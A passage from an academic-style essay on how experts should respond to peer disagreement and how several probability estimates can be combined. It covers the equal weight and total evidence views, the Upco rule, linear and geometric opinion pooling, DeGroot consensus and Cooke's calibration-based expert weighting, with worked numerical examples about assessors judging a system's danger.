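Psychologists have found some of the behaviour these models assume. In experiments by Collins and colleagues (2018), which Olsson cites in support of Laputa, people lowered their opinion of a source after it made an unexpected claim and gave less weight to claims from sources they considered unreliable. Marks and colleagues (2019), cited by Weatherall and O'Connor, found that people were less likely to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they believed the person didn't share their politics. These results support the idea that people discount those who disagree with them, but they don't show that the discount ever becomes large enough to end all influence, which permanent camps require in *Scientific Polarization*.

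O'Connor and Weatherall's main example of a divided scientific community is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that patients benefit from long treatment. They cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most doctors disagree, citing controlled trials in which long treatment did not help. Each side distrusts the other's evidence. The majority regard the dissenters as quacks, and the dissenters suspect the majority's researchers of serving industry.

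The mutual distrust fits the model, but the source of the doubters' evidence does not. In the simulation, doubters remain doubters partly because they never test the option they doubt, whereas doctors who doubt long antibiotic treatment rely on trials of that treatment. O'Connor and Weatherall use the case as an illustration and do not estimate *m* from it. To estimate it, a researcher would need to know what doctors on each side believed before a study appeared and how much their beliefs changed afterwards, depending on who ran it.

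For cases where the model applies, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence, since each camp's views may be closer to theirs than to the other camp's. An organizer could easily check first whether distrust is the problem by showing assessors the same result with and without the name of the laboratory that produced it. If the assessors change their views by the same amount either way, distrust of that laboratory is not what keeps them apart.

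## How far to move when another expert disagrees

Suppose Ruth trusts Karl and regards him as an epistemic peer, but they still disagree about whether a system is dangerous after exchanging all their records. She has to decide how far his opinion, taken by itself, should move hers. Philosophers have debated this since the mid-2000s. Their answers are advice, and whether experts follow it is a separate, empirical question.

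### Equal weight

According to the equal weight view, which Elga defends, a person should give a peer's assessment the same weight as her own. When the two conflict, she should think herself no more likely to be right than the peer.

Elga's argument starts with two friends who watch a horse race and consider each other equally good judges. One becomes confident that horse A won, and the other becomes equally confident that horse B won. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right and her friend was wrong, she would have some evidence that she is the better judge. After ten such disagreements, she would expect to have been right in seven. Elga finds it absurd that she could then conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking a result.

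Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view but gives a simple case in its favour. Two people own thermometers that have been equally reliable, but one now reads 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be silly for either owner to prefer a reading because it came from his own thermometer, and a defender of equal weight sees no reason to treat judgments differently. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, quote a similar example from David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out in her head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. Christensen thinks these two friends should now give both figures roughly equal credence.

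Elga raises two objections to his own view. First, some of a person's peers will disagree with her on almost any hard question, so she would apparently have to suspend judgment on most controversial matters in politics, philosophy and science. Second, if she has 99 peers, her own careful study of a question counts for only a hundredth of the total, so she might as well poll them instead.

The second objection seems weak when the peers have worked independently. Someone who watches a race with 99 equally sharp-eyed spectators is only one of a hundred equally good witnesses. If the 99 took their opinion from one another, they should not be counted as 99 separate witnesses. Elga mentions a possible reply to the first objection, that people rarely share all their evidence and many of those who disagree with us are not our peers. However, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out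 that the view becomes trivial if a person may stop counting someone as a peer just for rejecting reasoning that she finds compelling. Ruth may decide that Karl is not her peer because he has misread such tests before, but not merely because he disagrees with her about this one.

### Standing firm

In 2005, Kelly defended what Elga calls the right-reasons view. On this view, if Ruth read the evidence correctly and Karl misread it, her opinion deserves more credit, so she should keep it and Karl should adopt it.

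The right-reasons view is not much help to Ruth and Karl in deciding what to do on Monday morning, because each believes they read the evidence correctly. The advice to believe what the evidence supports has the same problem, since people who misjudge evidence will misapply that advice too. The right-reasons view makes more sense as a standard by which a third person, who knows what the evidence supports, could evaluate Ruth and Karl.

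Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, gives the peer's opinion some weight. The reasonable belief after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the evidence the opinions provide. Kelly objects that under the equal weight view only the opinions matter, so people can turn unreasonable beliefs into reasonable ones just by comparing them. Suppose the test records support a credence of 20%, but Ruth has carelessly arrived at 80% and Karl at 70%. If they split the difference, they both end at 75%. It would be strange if 75% were now the reasonable credence, since the records still support 20%.

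A defender of equal weight can answer that the view concerns only how to respond to the news of a disagreement. Ruth may respond to that news properly and still hold a badly founded opinion, like the man with the biased view of Japan. But this narrower version of equal weight no longer settles Ruth's original question, which was what she should believe, all things considered. The total evidence view addresses that question but has no rule for how much the records and the opinions should each count.

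### Whether evidence permits more than one opinion

Kelly also describes a case in which two people have the same evidence, but one has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and the other has a slightly lower one. Both credences are reasonable, and each person has recognized all along that the other's would be. Under the equal weight view, both must move toward each other's credence when they meet, but it's hard to see why. Kelly is inclined to think that in some cases each person can reasonably give the other's opinion no weight.

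He suggests that a defender of equal weight should deny that this case is possible by adopting the uniqueness thesis, the claim that for any body of evidence and any proposition, exactly one level of confidence is rational. Permissivism is the opposing view that more than one level is sometimes rational on the same evidence.

Uniqueness is fairly plausible if people can only believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment. It is much less plausible for precise credences, where it implies that if 0.70 is rational then 0.69 is not. But equal weight needs precise credences to define the halfway point between two views. A theist and an atheist can meet halfway by becoming agnostics, but an atheist and an agnostic have no halfway point unless their views are assigned numbers, such as 0.1 and 0.5, which average to 0.3. Defenders of equal weight therefore have to rely on the less plausible version of uniqueness.

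Christensen argues that one should move toward a peer's view because the peer's disagreement is evidence that one has misinterpreted the original evidence. Nielsen and Stewart object that two Bayesians with different priors can disagree on the same evidence without either having made a mistake, as Ruth and Karl do after their first clean test.

So disagreement does not prove error, but it can be evidence of it. If most of Ruth and Karl's past disagreements involved a slip by one of them, the next one probably does too. They may also have reason to move when neither has slipped. Even if both thermometers work, the average of 68 and 72 can be a better estimate than either reading, because good instruments also have small errors. Permissivism therefore removes only one of the reasons for moving. If Ruth and Karl have checked each other's reasoning and found that only their priors differ, and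 neither has a record that favours one prior, a permissivist can allow both to keep their views.

### Disagreeing about disagreement

Suppose Ruth accepts the equal weight view, and Karl, whom she also considers a peer in philosophy, thinks people should stand firm. By her own view, she should move towards his, and so become less sure that she should move towards the views of peers who disagree with her. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that this refutes any view on which people should always give some ground, because its advice is incoherent when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. He retreats to a partly conciliatory view, on which people should give ground on many matters, but not on that one.

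Any basic rule for forming opinions that could recommend a rival rule would require its followers both to follow it and to abandon it. So although equal weight's exception for itself looks ad hoc, perhaps every such rule needs one.

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, tries a different reply to the charge that equal weight defeats itself. He begins with apparent counterexamples to equal weight. In one case of this kind, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a sensible colleague of six years suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody thinks the right response is to move halfway toward the colleague's view. Bogardus explains these cases by distinguishing between what people know from reports and what they know by direct acquaintance, and he extends this explanation to the self-defeat charge. The weakness is that Karl may be just as convinced that he can see directly that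 equal weight is wrong.

Assessors can usually ignore this objection because they are arguing about a system, not epistemology. It would matter to a review panel that disagreed about how to treat a dissenting member.

### Why "equal weight" is not yet a formula

Most philosophers, as Weber notes, take equal weight to mean adopting the arithmetic mean of the two credences. If Ruth is at 10% and Karl is at 50%, both should move to 30%. Jehle and Fitelson show that this conflicts with conditionalization. Their numbers fit a system with two components, either of which may be faulty:

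| | Ruth | Karl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components are faulty | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Only the first is faulty | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Only the second is faulty | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Neither is faulty | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

Suppose Ruth and Karl will learn that the first component is faulty. If they learn this before averaging their credences, Ruth's credence that the second is faulty becomes 33% and Karl's becomes 69%, for an average of 51%. If they average first, their shared credence that the second is faulty becomes 59% (32.5/55). They have the same information in both cases, so the order should not matter.

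Averaging also reverses a judgment that Ruth and Karl shared. Both thought that a fault in the first component made a fault in the second less likely. Learning of a fault in the first would have lowered Ruth's credence in a fault in the second from 40% to 33%, and Karl's from 70% to 69%. After averaging, it would raise their credence from 55% to 59%, although neither gave the other any reason to think that a fault in the first makes one in the second more likely.

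Jehle and Fitelson then ask whether peers could settle for credences close to the average. In this example, the peers can satisfy conditionalization only if they allow a new credence to miss the average by more than one sixteenth, or about 6 percentage points. They must also sometimes choose between ending in exact agreement and moving by equal amounts, either of which could reasonably be called "equal weight".

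*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes Elga's view that a person's credence in a disputed claim should equal her "prior conditional probability in that claim". This is the probability she would have given the claim before thinking it through, supposing that the disagreement would arise just as it did. Elga's formulation doesn't mention averages. She should give the two opinions equal weight only if she would have considered herself and the other person equally likely to be right in such a disagreement, as Danny and Janice do with their mathematics homework. For a horse race or a restaurant bill, judging how likely each person is to be right is enough to determine her new credence. But if one assessor gives a 10% probability that a system is dangerous and the other gives 20%, it makes little sense to ask which of them is right, because the system is either dangerous or it isn't.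 Ruth needs to know how strongly Karl's "20%" indicates danger.

### A peer's opinion as evidence

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simple rule for this. If Ruth's credence in a claim is *p* and Karl's is *q*, each should move to:

*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

Under the rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", an expert multiplies her odds by her peer's. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem under an assumption about how reliable the peer is. Suppose Karl rounds his credence to the nearest 10%. If the claim is true, Ruth thinks he will report 0% with probability 0, 10% with probability 1/55, 20% with probability 2/55, and so on up to 100% with probability 10/55. If the claim is false, she reverses the order, so that 0% has probability 10/55 and 100% has probability 0. A report of 90% then has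 probability 9/55 if the claim is true and 1/55 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. A credence of 90% also corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the same match holds for every report, so Ruth multiplies her odds by Karl's.

The result of averaging also depends on the order in which someone meets her peers. If she starts at 30% and averages first with a peer at 50% and then with one at 80%, she ends at 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 52.5%. Under Upco, she ends at 63% either way, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Easwaran and colleagues also consider their rule a version of equal weight, since swapping the two people's credences leaves the result unchanged.

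Under Upco, two experts who agree can both become more confident than either was. In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96% confidence in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though her colleague's answer supports hers. Upco raises it to over 99.8%. Each doctor had allowed a few per cent for the chance of a mistake. If the dosage is wrong, both must have made a mistake and arrived at the same wrong dosage, which is unlikely unless something led them both to it, such as an outdated table.

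Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, and it depends heavily on independence. They compare juries whose members are each right 80% of the time. By their rule, ten jurors who unanimously find a claim true support it exactly as much as a jury that splits 1,010 to 1,000 in its favor. They note that many people would trust the unanimous ten more, and they consider this a mistake. But if 2,010 independent jurors were each right 80% of the time, a nearly even split would be almost impossible. Anyone who saw one should conclude that the jurors were not independent or not that reliable, so people may be right to trust the unanimous ten more.

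### Two evaluators who both say 20%

Now suppose Ruth and Karl each started with a credence of 10% that a system is dangerous, and each has reached 20%. What should they believe after comparing notes?

If Ruth and Karl both reached 20% by reading the same test results, and neither doubts their reading, they should stay at 20%. Ruth learns nothing from Karl's report that she had not already taken into account.

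Suppose instead that they ran separate tests whose results are independent given the truth. This means that if we already knew whether the system was dangerous, learning one result would not help us predict the other. Each expert moved from odds of 1/9 to odds of 1/4, so each test had a likelihood ratio of 9/4. Together, the tests give odds of 1/9 × 9/4 × 9/4 = 9/16, a credence of 36%.

Upco gives a third answer. Multiplying odds of 1/4 by odds of 1/4 gives 1/16, or 5.9%. Two people who have both become more worried would end up less worried than when they started. This happens because a credence below one half always counts as evidence against the claim under the simple rule. The rule would be right if both had started at 50%:

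| Where both started | Where they should end, if they saw the same evidence | Where they should end, if their evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 5.9% |

Easwaran and colleagues anticipate this. They call the report that would leave a listener's credence unchanged the break-even point, and they allow it to differ from 50%. In Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, a friend who gives Saturday an 80% chance of sun has added nothing to what everyone knew. If *d* is the credence that both people started from, the corrected rule is:

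new odds = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*q*/(1 − *q*)] ÷ [*d*/(1 − *d*)]

With *p* and *q* at 20% and *d* at 10%, this gives 36%. The formula also covers complete deference. If Ruth is still at 10%, and Karl started from everything she knew and then ran a test, *p* equals *d* and she should adopt his 20%.

A break-even point of 50% fails badly when a question has many possible answers. Suppose someone has no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells him that it is either April 8 or April 9, with 50% credence in each. If he applies Upco to the question "Is it April 8 or not?", his credence in April 8 stays at 1 in 365. If he applies it to the full list of 365 days, that credence rises to 50%. Assessors could get a similar discrepancy by dividing "dangerous" into several kinds of danger.

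The starting points matter even more when they differ. Suppose that Ruth started at 10% and Karl at 50%, and that independent tests have brought them both to 20%. Her test pointed towards danger, with a likelihood ratio of 9/4, while his pointed away from it, with a ratio of 1/4. If they exchange these results and keep their own priors, she falls to 5.9% and he rises to 36%. Sharing the evidence reveals the difference in their priors, which their separate test results had happened to cancel out.

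Most real cases lie between complete overlap and independence. If Ruth and Karl both started at 10%, and half the strength of each one's evidence (a factor of 1.5 out of 2.25) came from a report they had both read, their combined estimate should be 27%. So Karl's "20%" is of little use to Ruth unless she also knows what probability he started from and how much of his evidence she has already seen.

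If she can learn his prior, she can use his opinion even if she would never have held that prior herself. This bears on the dispute over uniqueness, because some philosophers argue for uniqueness roughly on the ground that common standards of reasoning let people rely on one another's conclusions. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) uses Upco to criticize this argument. It draws on Franz Dietrich's proof that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

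### Experts who are neither equal nor independent

Mulligan thinks Upco's assumption of independence makes it useless in practice. Jurors hear the same trial, weather forecasters read the same radar data, and philosophers have much the same training. Even a conversation can create dependence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a woman has a credence of 80% and two other people each have 60%. If she applies Upco to their original opinions, she moves to 90%. If the other two have already updated on each other before she meets them, she moves to 95%, because she counts each of their opinions twice.

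Easwaran and colleagues leave the general problem open but suggest raising each person's credence to a power. Someone who thinks five partly dependent peers are worth three independent ones could raise each peer's credence to the power of 3/5, and someone who thinks one peer is worth two ordinary ones could raise her credence to the power of 2. Mulligan objects with an example in which he has a credence of 40% and an expert he considers his superior has 70%. Raising her credence to the power of 2 moves him to 78%, so he ends up more confident than the expert he was deferring to.

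That would be right if she were underconfident, for instance if 84% of the claims she rated at 70% were true. But an expert can be better than her colleagues without being underconfident. A single power has to account for competence, caution and dependence, which call for different corrections.

Mulligan proposes instead to model each case in full, treating every stated credence as evidence. After updating on Karl's report, Ruth would ask how probable a third assessor's report is, given what Karl said, if the claim is true and if it is false. She would treat any further reports the same way. If the third assessor always copies Karl, her report is certain once his is known, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change Ruth's credence. The same method accounts for differences in competence, since a better assessor's reports depend more strongly on whether the claim is true.

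For everyday use, Mulligan recommends a simplification that the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish published in 1985:

new credence = own credence + λ₂(*c*₂ − μ₂) + λ₃(*c*₃ − μ₃) + …

Here *c*₂ is the second person's reported credence, μ₂ is the credence the listener expected them to report, and λ₂ measures how much independent insight the person adds. A report that matches expectations has no effect. For example, if a listener expects a conservative colleague to say that a tax rise on the rich is unjust, hearing him say so should barely move her, but hearing him say that the tax is just would be informative.

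Mulligan applies the formula to the three gamblers mentioned earlier, all of whom are now 80% confident that a certain horse will win. The first gambler expected the second, who shares his method, to be 80% confident, and gives her a λ of 0.01, so her agreement leaves him at 80%. He expected the third, who uses a different method, to be only 40% confident, and gives that gambler a λ of 0.30, so the third's agreement raises his confidence to 92%.

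He cannot choose these values freely. If the third gambler expected a report of 40% and used a λ above one third, a report of 100% would push his credence above 100%. This restriction makes the formula too cautious in some cases. Suppose that Ruth and Karl's independent tests each catch 90% of dangerous systems and raise a false alarm on 40% of safe ones, and that both tests have found a problem. Before hearing Karl's report, Ruth, whose credence is 20%, would have expected him to report 10.9% on average. The largest λ that the restriction allows is then about 0.9, which raises her credence only to 28%, whereas Bayes' theorem gives 36%.

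Mulligan also uses the formula to reinterpret the philosophical debate. When λ is one half and the expected report equals one's own credence, the formula gives equal weight, which suits the restaurant bill. When λ is close to zero, it gives steadfastness, which suits the colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. The two views then apply to different situations, so there is no need to choose one for all cases. This seems right, but the formula does not explain why λ should be one half at the restaurant. Mulligan picks that value because the diners are peers, so he has decided how much the friend's opinion should count before he does the calculation.

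### Probabilities that nobody has

The main objection to full modelling is that nobody can supply the probabilities it requires. Easwaran and colleagues agree that conditionalization is the correct standard for anyone who has them, but show how quickly the task grows. Suppose Ruth is interested in two yes-or-no claims and has one peer, whose credences are always multiples of 25%. He could hold 35 different sets of credences, and the claims could turn out in four ways, so she has 140 combinations to consider. With two peers whose credences are multiples of 10%, there are more than 300,000. And if she has only just met an expert from another country, she can hardly have had prior probabilities for what that expert would say. *Pooling* compares four simple rules that people could use when conditionalizing is impractical, and finds that each works well for some purposes and badly for others.

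But Karl has made only one report, so Ruth needs to know only how many times more probable that report is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. If he tells her his prior and shows her his evidence, she can work out most of this without modeling his mind. When she can't tell how much their evidence overlaps, she can calculate the answer for complete overlap and for independence (20% and 36% in the example).

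She can then check whether the difference affects what she should do. If running a dangerous system is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, she should hold it back at both 20% and 36%, so the overlap does not matter. If it is only three times as bad, she should run the system at 20% but hold it back at 36%, so the overlap matters and she should ask Karl which tests he has seen. The right figure could also fall outside this range, because two results can reveal more together than separately, as when Ruth and Karl each inspected one of two components.

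## Combining several expert opinions into one

Suppose Ruth and Karl sit on a panel whose chair must send a minister a single probability that a system is dangerous. Ruth's credence is 1% and Karl's is 20%. The chair needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns several people's credences into one.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that the right rule for combining expert opinions depends on how the combined opinion will be used. A panel may want a compromise, which members use when they speak for the group while keeping their own opinions, or a consensus, which they all adopt. If the aim is to represent the members fairly, they may deserve equal weight, but if the aim is accuracy, the better experts should count for more. The choice also depends on whether the members formed their opinions from the same information. By the 1980s, statisticians had proposed so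 many rules that *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) organized its survey around a taxonomy of them. The two best known are linear and geometric pooling.

### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic mean. If the experts' credences are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and their weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are at least 0 and sum to 1, then:

group credence = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

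With equal weights, the panel's credence is 10.5%.

Geometric pooling multiplies credences instead of adding them. For each possibility, the chair raises each expert's credence to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. With two equally weighted experts, this is the square root of the product of their credences, which is √(0.01 × 0.20) = 0.045 for "dangerous" and √(0.99 × 0.80) = 0.890 for "safe". These sum to 0.935, so the chair divides both by their sum, which gives a 4.8% credence in danger.

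The geometric pool is closer to Ruth's figure because it takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Karl's odds are about 25 times hers, so the pool's odds are about five times hers and a fifth of his. The geometric pool is also sensitive to very small credences. If Ruth had said one in a million, the linear pool would have fallen only to 10%, but the geometric pool would have fallen to 0.05%. If she had said zero, the geometric pool would have been zero whatever Karl said, so any one expert can veto a possibility. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for experts who give every possibility some credence.

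Now a test result favours danger with a likelihood ratio of 10. The chair can update the panel's credence, or ask Ruth and Karl to update theirs and then pool the new ones.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.5% becomes 54% | 9.2% and 71.4% give 40% |
| Geometric | 4.8% becomes 33% | 9.2% and 71.4% give 33% |

Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the experts update on the result before or after their opinions are pooled, because the result multiplies both experts' odds by 10, and the geometric mean of 10 and 10 is 10. The same holds for any weights that sum to 1. Albert Madansky named this property external Bayesianity in 1964. Without it, whoever controlled when the panel saw the result could choose whether the minister read 40% or 54%. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that,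 under some regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only rule with this property. Dietrich and List consider those conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

The linear figures differ because updating an average of the experts' opinions also changes the experts' weights. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability the expert had given to the evidence. Karl thought the result about 2.6 times as probable as Ruth did, so his weight rises from 50% to 72%. Averaging Ruth's 9.2% and Karl's 71.4% with weights of 28% and 72% gives 54%.

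Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, think such a change in the weights may be reasonable. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one of whom was confident that a horse had won yesterday and one of whom doubted it. When a newspaper reports that it did win, the first has the better record and should perhaps count for more today. On this view, it is a mistake to keep the weights at 50% after the evidence arrives. This treats the weights like credences about which expert has the right probabilities, and a chair who does not think of them that way has less reason to accept the change.

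### Properties that no rule can combine

An advantage of linear pooling is that the panel's credence in a claim depends only on the members' credences in that claim. This property, called eventwise independence, lets a panel consider a long list of questions one at a time, and adding questions to the list does not change its answers to the others.

Geometric pooling lacks this property. Suppose the chair divides "dangerous" into chemical and cyber danger, and the system can have at most one of them. Ruth splits her 1% into 0.9% chemical and 0.1% cyber, and Karl splits his 20% into 2% chemical and 18% cyber. If the chair pools over chemical danger, cyber danger and safety, the total for danger drops from 4.8% to 2.9%, although neither expert's credence in danger has changed. Geometric pooling lowers the credence of possibilities on which experts differ, and here they differ about the kind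 of danger. The pooled credence can even differ from one that all the experts share. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Geometric pooling raises the chance of no rain to 51.5%.

A pooling rule preserves unanimity if the group adopts the experts' credences whenever they agree about everything. In the early 1980s, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that when there are more than two possible states, only linear pooling has both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Madansky had already shown that linear pooling is externally Bayesian in all cases only if one expert gets all the weight. Together, these results imply that no rule can have all three properties unless it copies one expert.

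Both kinds of pooling can also create a connection between events that every expert considers unrelated. Suppose Ruth thinks each of a system's two components has a 10% chance of being faulty, and Karl thinks each has a 50% chance. Both consider the faults independent, so Ruth puts the chance that both components are faulty at 1% and Karl puts it at 25%. Linear pooling gives 30% for each fault and 13% for both together, so learning of one fault would raise the panel's credence in the other from 30% to 43%. Geometric pooling over the four combinations keeps the faults independent, at 25% each and 6.25% together, but it may not if the chair divides the combinations more finely. Dietrich and List cite a 1987 proof by Genest and Wagner that every linear or geometric rule can create such a connection unless it copies one expert.

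Elkin and Pettigrew regard this as a serious practical flaw. They describe a group that prices some bets by its averaged credences and others as if the events were still independent, and so loses $52.50 whatever happens. But the group could avoid the loss by pricing every bet by its averages. The panel's 43% also makes sense if the chair doesn't know whether Ruth or Karl has the right fault rate. One fault is then evidence for Karl's higher rate, and so for a second fault. Dietrich and List suggest that a rule needs to preserve independence only where that independence reflects how the events are causally connected.

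Yes-or-no judgments are harder to combine than probabilities. Suppose three assessors agree that a system is unsafe if and only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are weak. The first accepts both claims, the second accepts only the capability, and the third accepts only the weak safeguards. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also denies that the system is unsafe. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List show that the kinds of requirements that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments. Similar results hold under some conditions when the experts and the group must choose their probabilities from a fixed scale, such as multiples of 10%.

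### Accuracy and deference

If the chair cares mainly about accuracy, linear pooling has a guarantee that geometric pooling lacks. If the system turns out to be dangerous, Ruth's squared error is 0.98 and Karl's is 0.64, for an average of 0.81, while the linear pool's error is 0.80. If the system is safe, the average error is 0.020 and the pool's is 0.011. In both cases the pool's error is 0.009 lower, which is the variance of the two opinions. An equal-weight linear pool therefore always does better on average than an expert picked at random, whenever the experts disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew prove that no other rule guarantees this. The geometric pool, for example, has an error of only 0.002 if the system is safe, but 0.91 if it is dangerous, which is worse than the experts' average of 0.81.

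The guarantee is modest because an expert picked at random is a low standard for comparison. If the system is safe, the chair would have done far better by adopting Ruth's opinion.

Another argument for linear pooling comes from Pettigrew, who proved that if the group's credences are not a linear pool, there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate, on the usual measures of accuracy. For a single claim, this rules out only figures below 1% or above 20%, so it doesn't count against 4.8%. With several claims it rules out more, including the geometric pool over chemical danger, cyber danger and safety. A chair could instead choose the credences with the smallest total distance from the experts' own. This gives linear pooling if she measures distance by squared differences and geometric pooling if she uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

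Linear pooling has a problem when the chair has no opinion of her own. If she is a Bayesian and thinks the experts might differ, she cannot plan to adopt either expert's credence if she hears only that one, and their average if she hears both. On hearing Karl's 20%, she moves to 20%, and she cannot expect Ruth's figure to change her credence on average. Since she plans to average the two figures, she must expect Ruth's to be 20% on average. By the same reasoning, if she hears Ruth first, Ruth's figure must be her best estimate of Karl's. Two uncertain quantities can each be the best estimate of the other only if they are always equal.

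### When the experts have different evidence

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for experts who share all their information but interpret it differently. For experts with independent private information, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' credences without taking a root and corrects for their prior credences. For two experts with a common prior, this is the corrected version of Upco. If Ruth and Karl both started at 10%, her evidence divided the odds by 11 and his multiplied them by 2.25, so the panel's credence should be 2.2%.

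Geometric pooling would understate the combined evidence of experts who had seen different data. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Taj and Ursula start with the same credences about how biased a coin is. Taj sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and Ursula sees 80 heads in 200 other tosses. The geometric pool of their opinions is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 150 tosses, which is half the evidence they have together.

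The result is different when each expert's evidence rules out some states completely. The system described earlier is dangerous if and only if its two components come from different versions. Ruth has seen that the first component is old, and Karl has seen that the second is new. Each puts the probability of danger at 50%, so pooling those two figures gives 50% under either rule. But if they report credences for all four combinations of old and new, only "first old, second new" has a positive credence from both. The geometric pool gives that combination 100%, so the panel learns that the system is dangerous. This happens because the square root of zero is still zero, whereas taking the square root halves the force of weaker evidence.

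This is partly why geometric pooling has defenders even when experts have private information. *Support for Geometric Pooling* considers people who share a prior, learn different things and announce their new credences. It finds that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling is equivalent to rules compatible with full Bayesian updating. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this helps in practice. To pool over complete states, the chair must collect every expert's credence in each state, and it would be easier to ask the experts what they learned.

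### Averaging until everyone agrees

These rules give the chair a number but don't change Ruth's or Karl's credence. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a way for a group to reach a consensus itself. Each person assigns weights to everyone, including herself, and replaces her credence with the weighted average. They then repeat this with the new credences.

Suppose Ruth gives herself a weight of 90% and Karl 10%, while Karl gives himself 80% and Ruth 20%. After one round their credences are 2.9% and 16.2%, and after two they are 4.2% and 13.5%. Each round shrinks the gap by 30%, so after ten rounds they are about half a percentage point apart, and both approach 7.3%. This is the linear pool of their original credences with weights of two thirds for Ruth and one third for Karl. Ruth ends up with twice Karl's influence because he gives her twice the weight that she gives him.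 Larger groups also reach consensus if the weights stay fixed, each person gives some weight to their own opinion, and chains of positive weight connect each person to every other.

The process could explain why a committee's opinions draw together, but Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner also defended it as advice in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*. They treated weights as a measure of respect for other people's expertise, so if Ruth gives Karl's opinion a positive weight but refuses to move, she is acting as if his weight were zero. A critic could accept this argument for the first round but reject it for the second, because Ruth already took Karl's opinion into account when she moved to 2.9%, and his new opinion of 16.2% combines only his old one and hers. Lehrer and Wagner's fuller theory avoids simple repetition by having people also consider each other's ability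 to judge expertise and revise their weights accordingly, but it then needs a series of such judgments.

Consensus reached this way is not evidence of truth. Ruth and Karl's weights would bring them together whether or not the system was dangerous, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The 7.3% figure can still be informative, but it contains only information from their original opinions. A minister who hears that both members now say 7.3% should not treat this as two independent estimates.

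In 2002, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a variant in which people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. Suppose that in each round, each person adopts the average of all the credences within 10 percentage points of hers, including her own. Ruth and Karl, at 1% and 20%, would never change their credences. If a third member joins at 10%, both are close enough to take that member's credence into account, and after two rounds all three are at 10.3%. If the third member joins at 5% instead, Karl stays at 20% because nobody else is within 10 points of him, while the other two settle at 3%.

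Whether this panel reaches a consensus therefore depends on whether it happens to include someone in between. In larger simulated groups, a narrow limit leaves many camps, a wider one leaves about two, and a still wider one produces consensus. The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations form camps in a similar way, but they also run experiments, whereas people in the basic Hegselmann–Krause model learn only from each other's opinions.

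### Choosing the weights

Every weighted rule needs a source for its weights. In one of Mulligan's examples, a person averages the credences of eleven people, including her own, with weights from 4% to 16%. Mulligan says the only challenge is assessing their relative competence. That challenge is considerable, because people may overrate themselves or their friends, and reputation may not help. The mathematician Roger Cooke reports in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, that how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status.

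The chair also can't give each expert more weight on that expert's own subject. Suppose a system has a software fault, a hardware fault or neither. Ruth, the software specialist, puts the probabilities at 30%, 10% and 60%, and Karl, the hardware specialist, puts them at 10%, 30% and 60%. If the chair follows Ruth on software and Karl on hardware, the three figures are 30%, 30% and 60%, which sum to 120%. Dietrich and List point out that linear pooling guarantees coherent probabilities only if each expert keeps the same weight for every claim.

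Cooke's Classical Model bases the experts' weights on a test. The experts answer calibration questions from their field, to which the organizer knows the answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. If her probabilities are accurate, then over 20 questions the true value should fall below her low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once.

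The calibration score measures how well her results fit this pattern. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines it as a *p*-value, which is roughly the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly by chance. With the standard approximation, an expert whose 20 results split 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. One whose results split 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores 0.00014, because the truth fell outside her range half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

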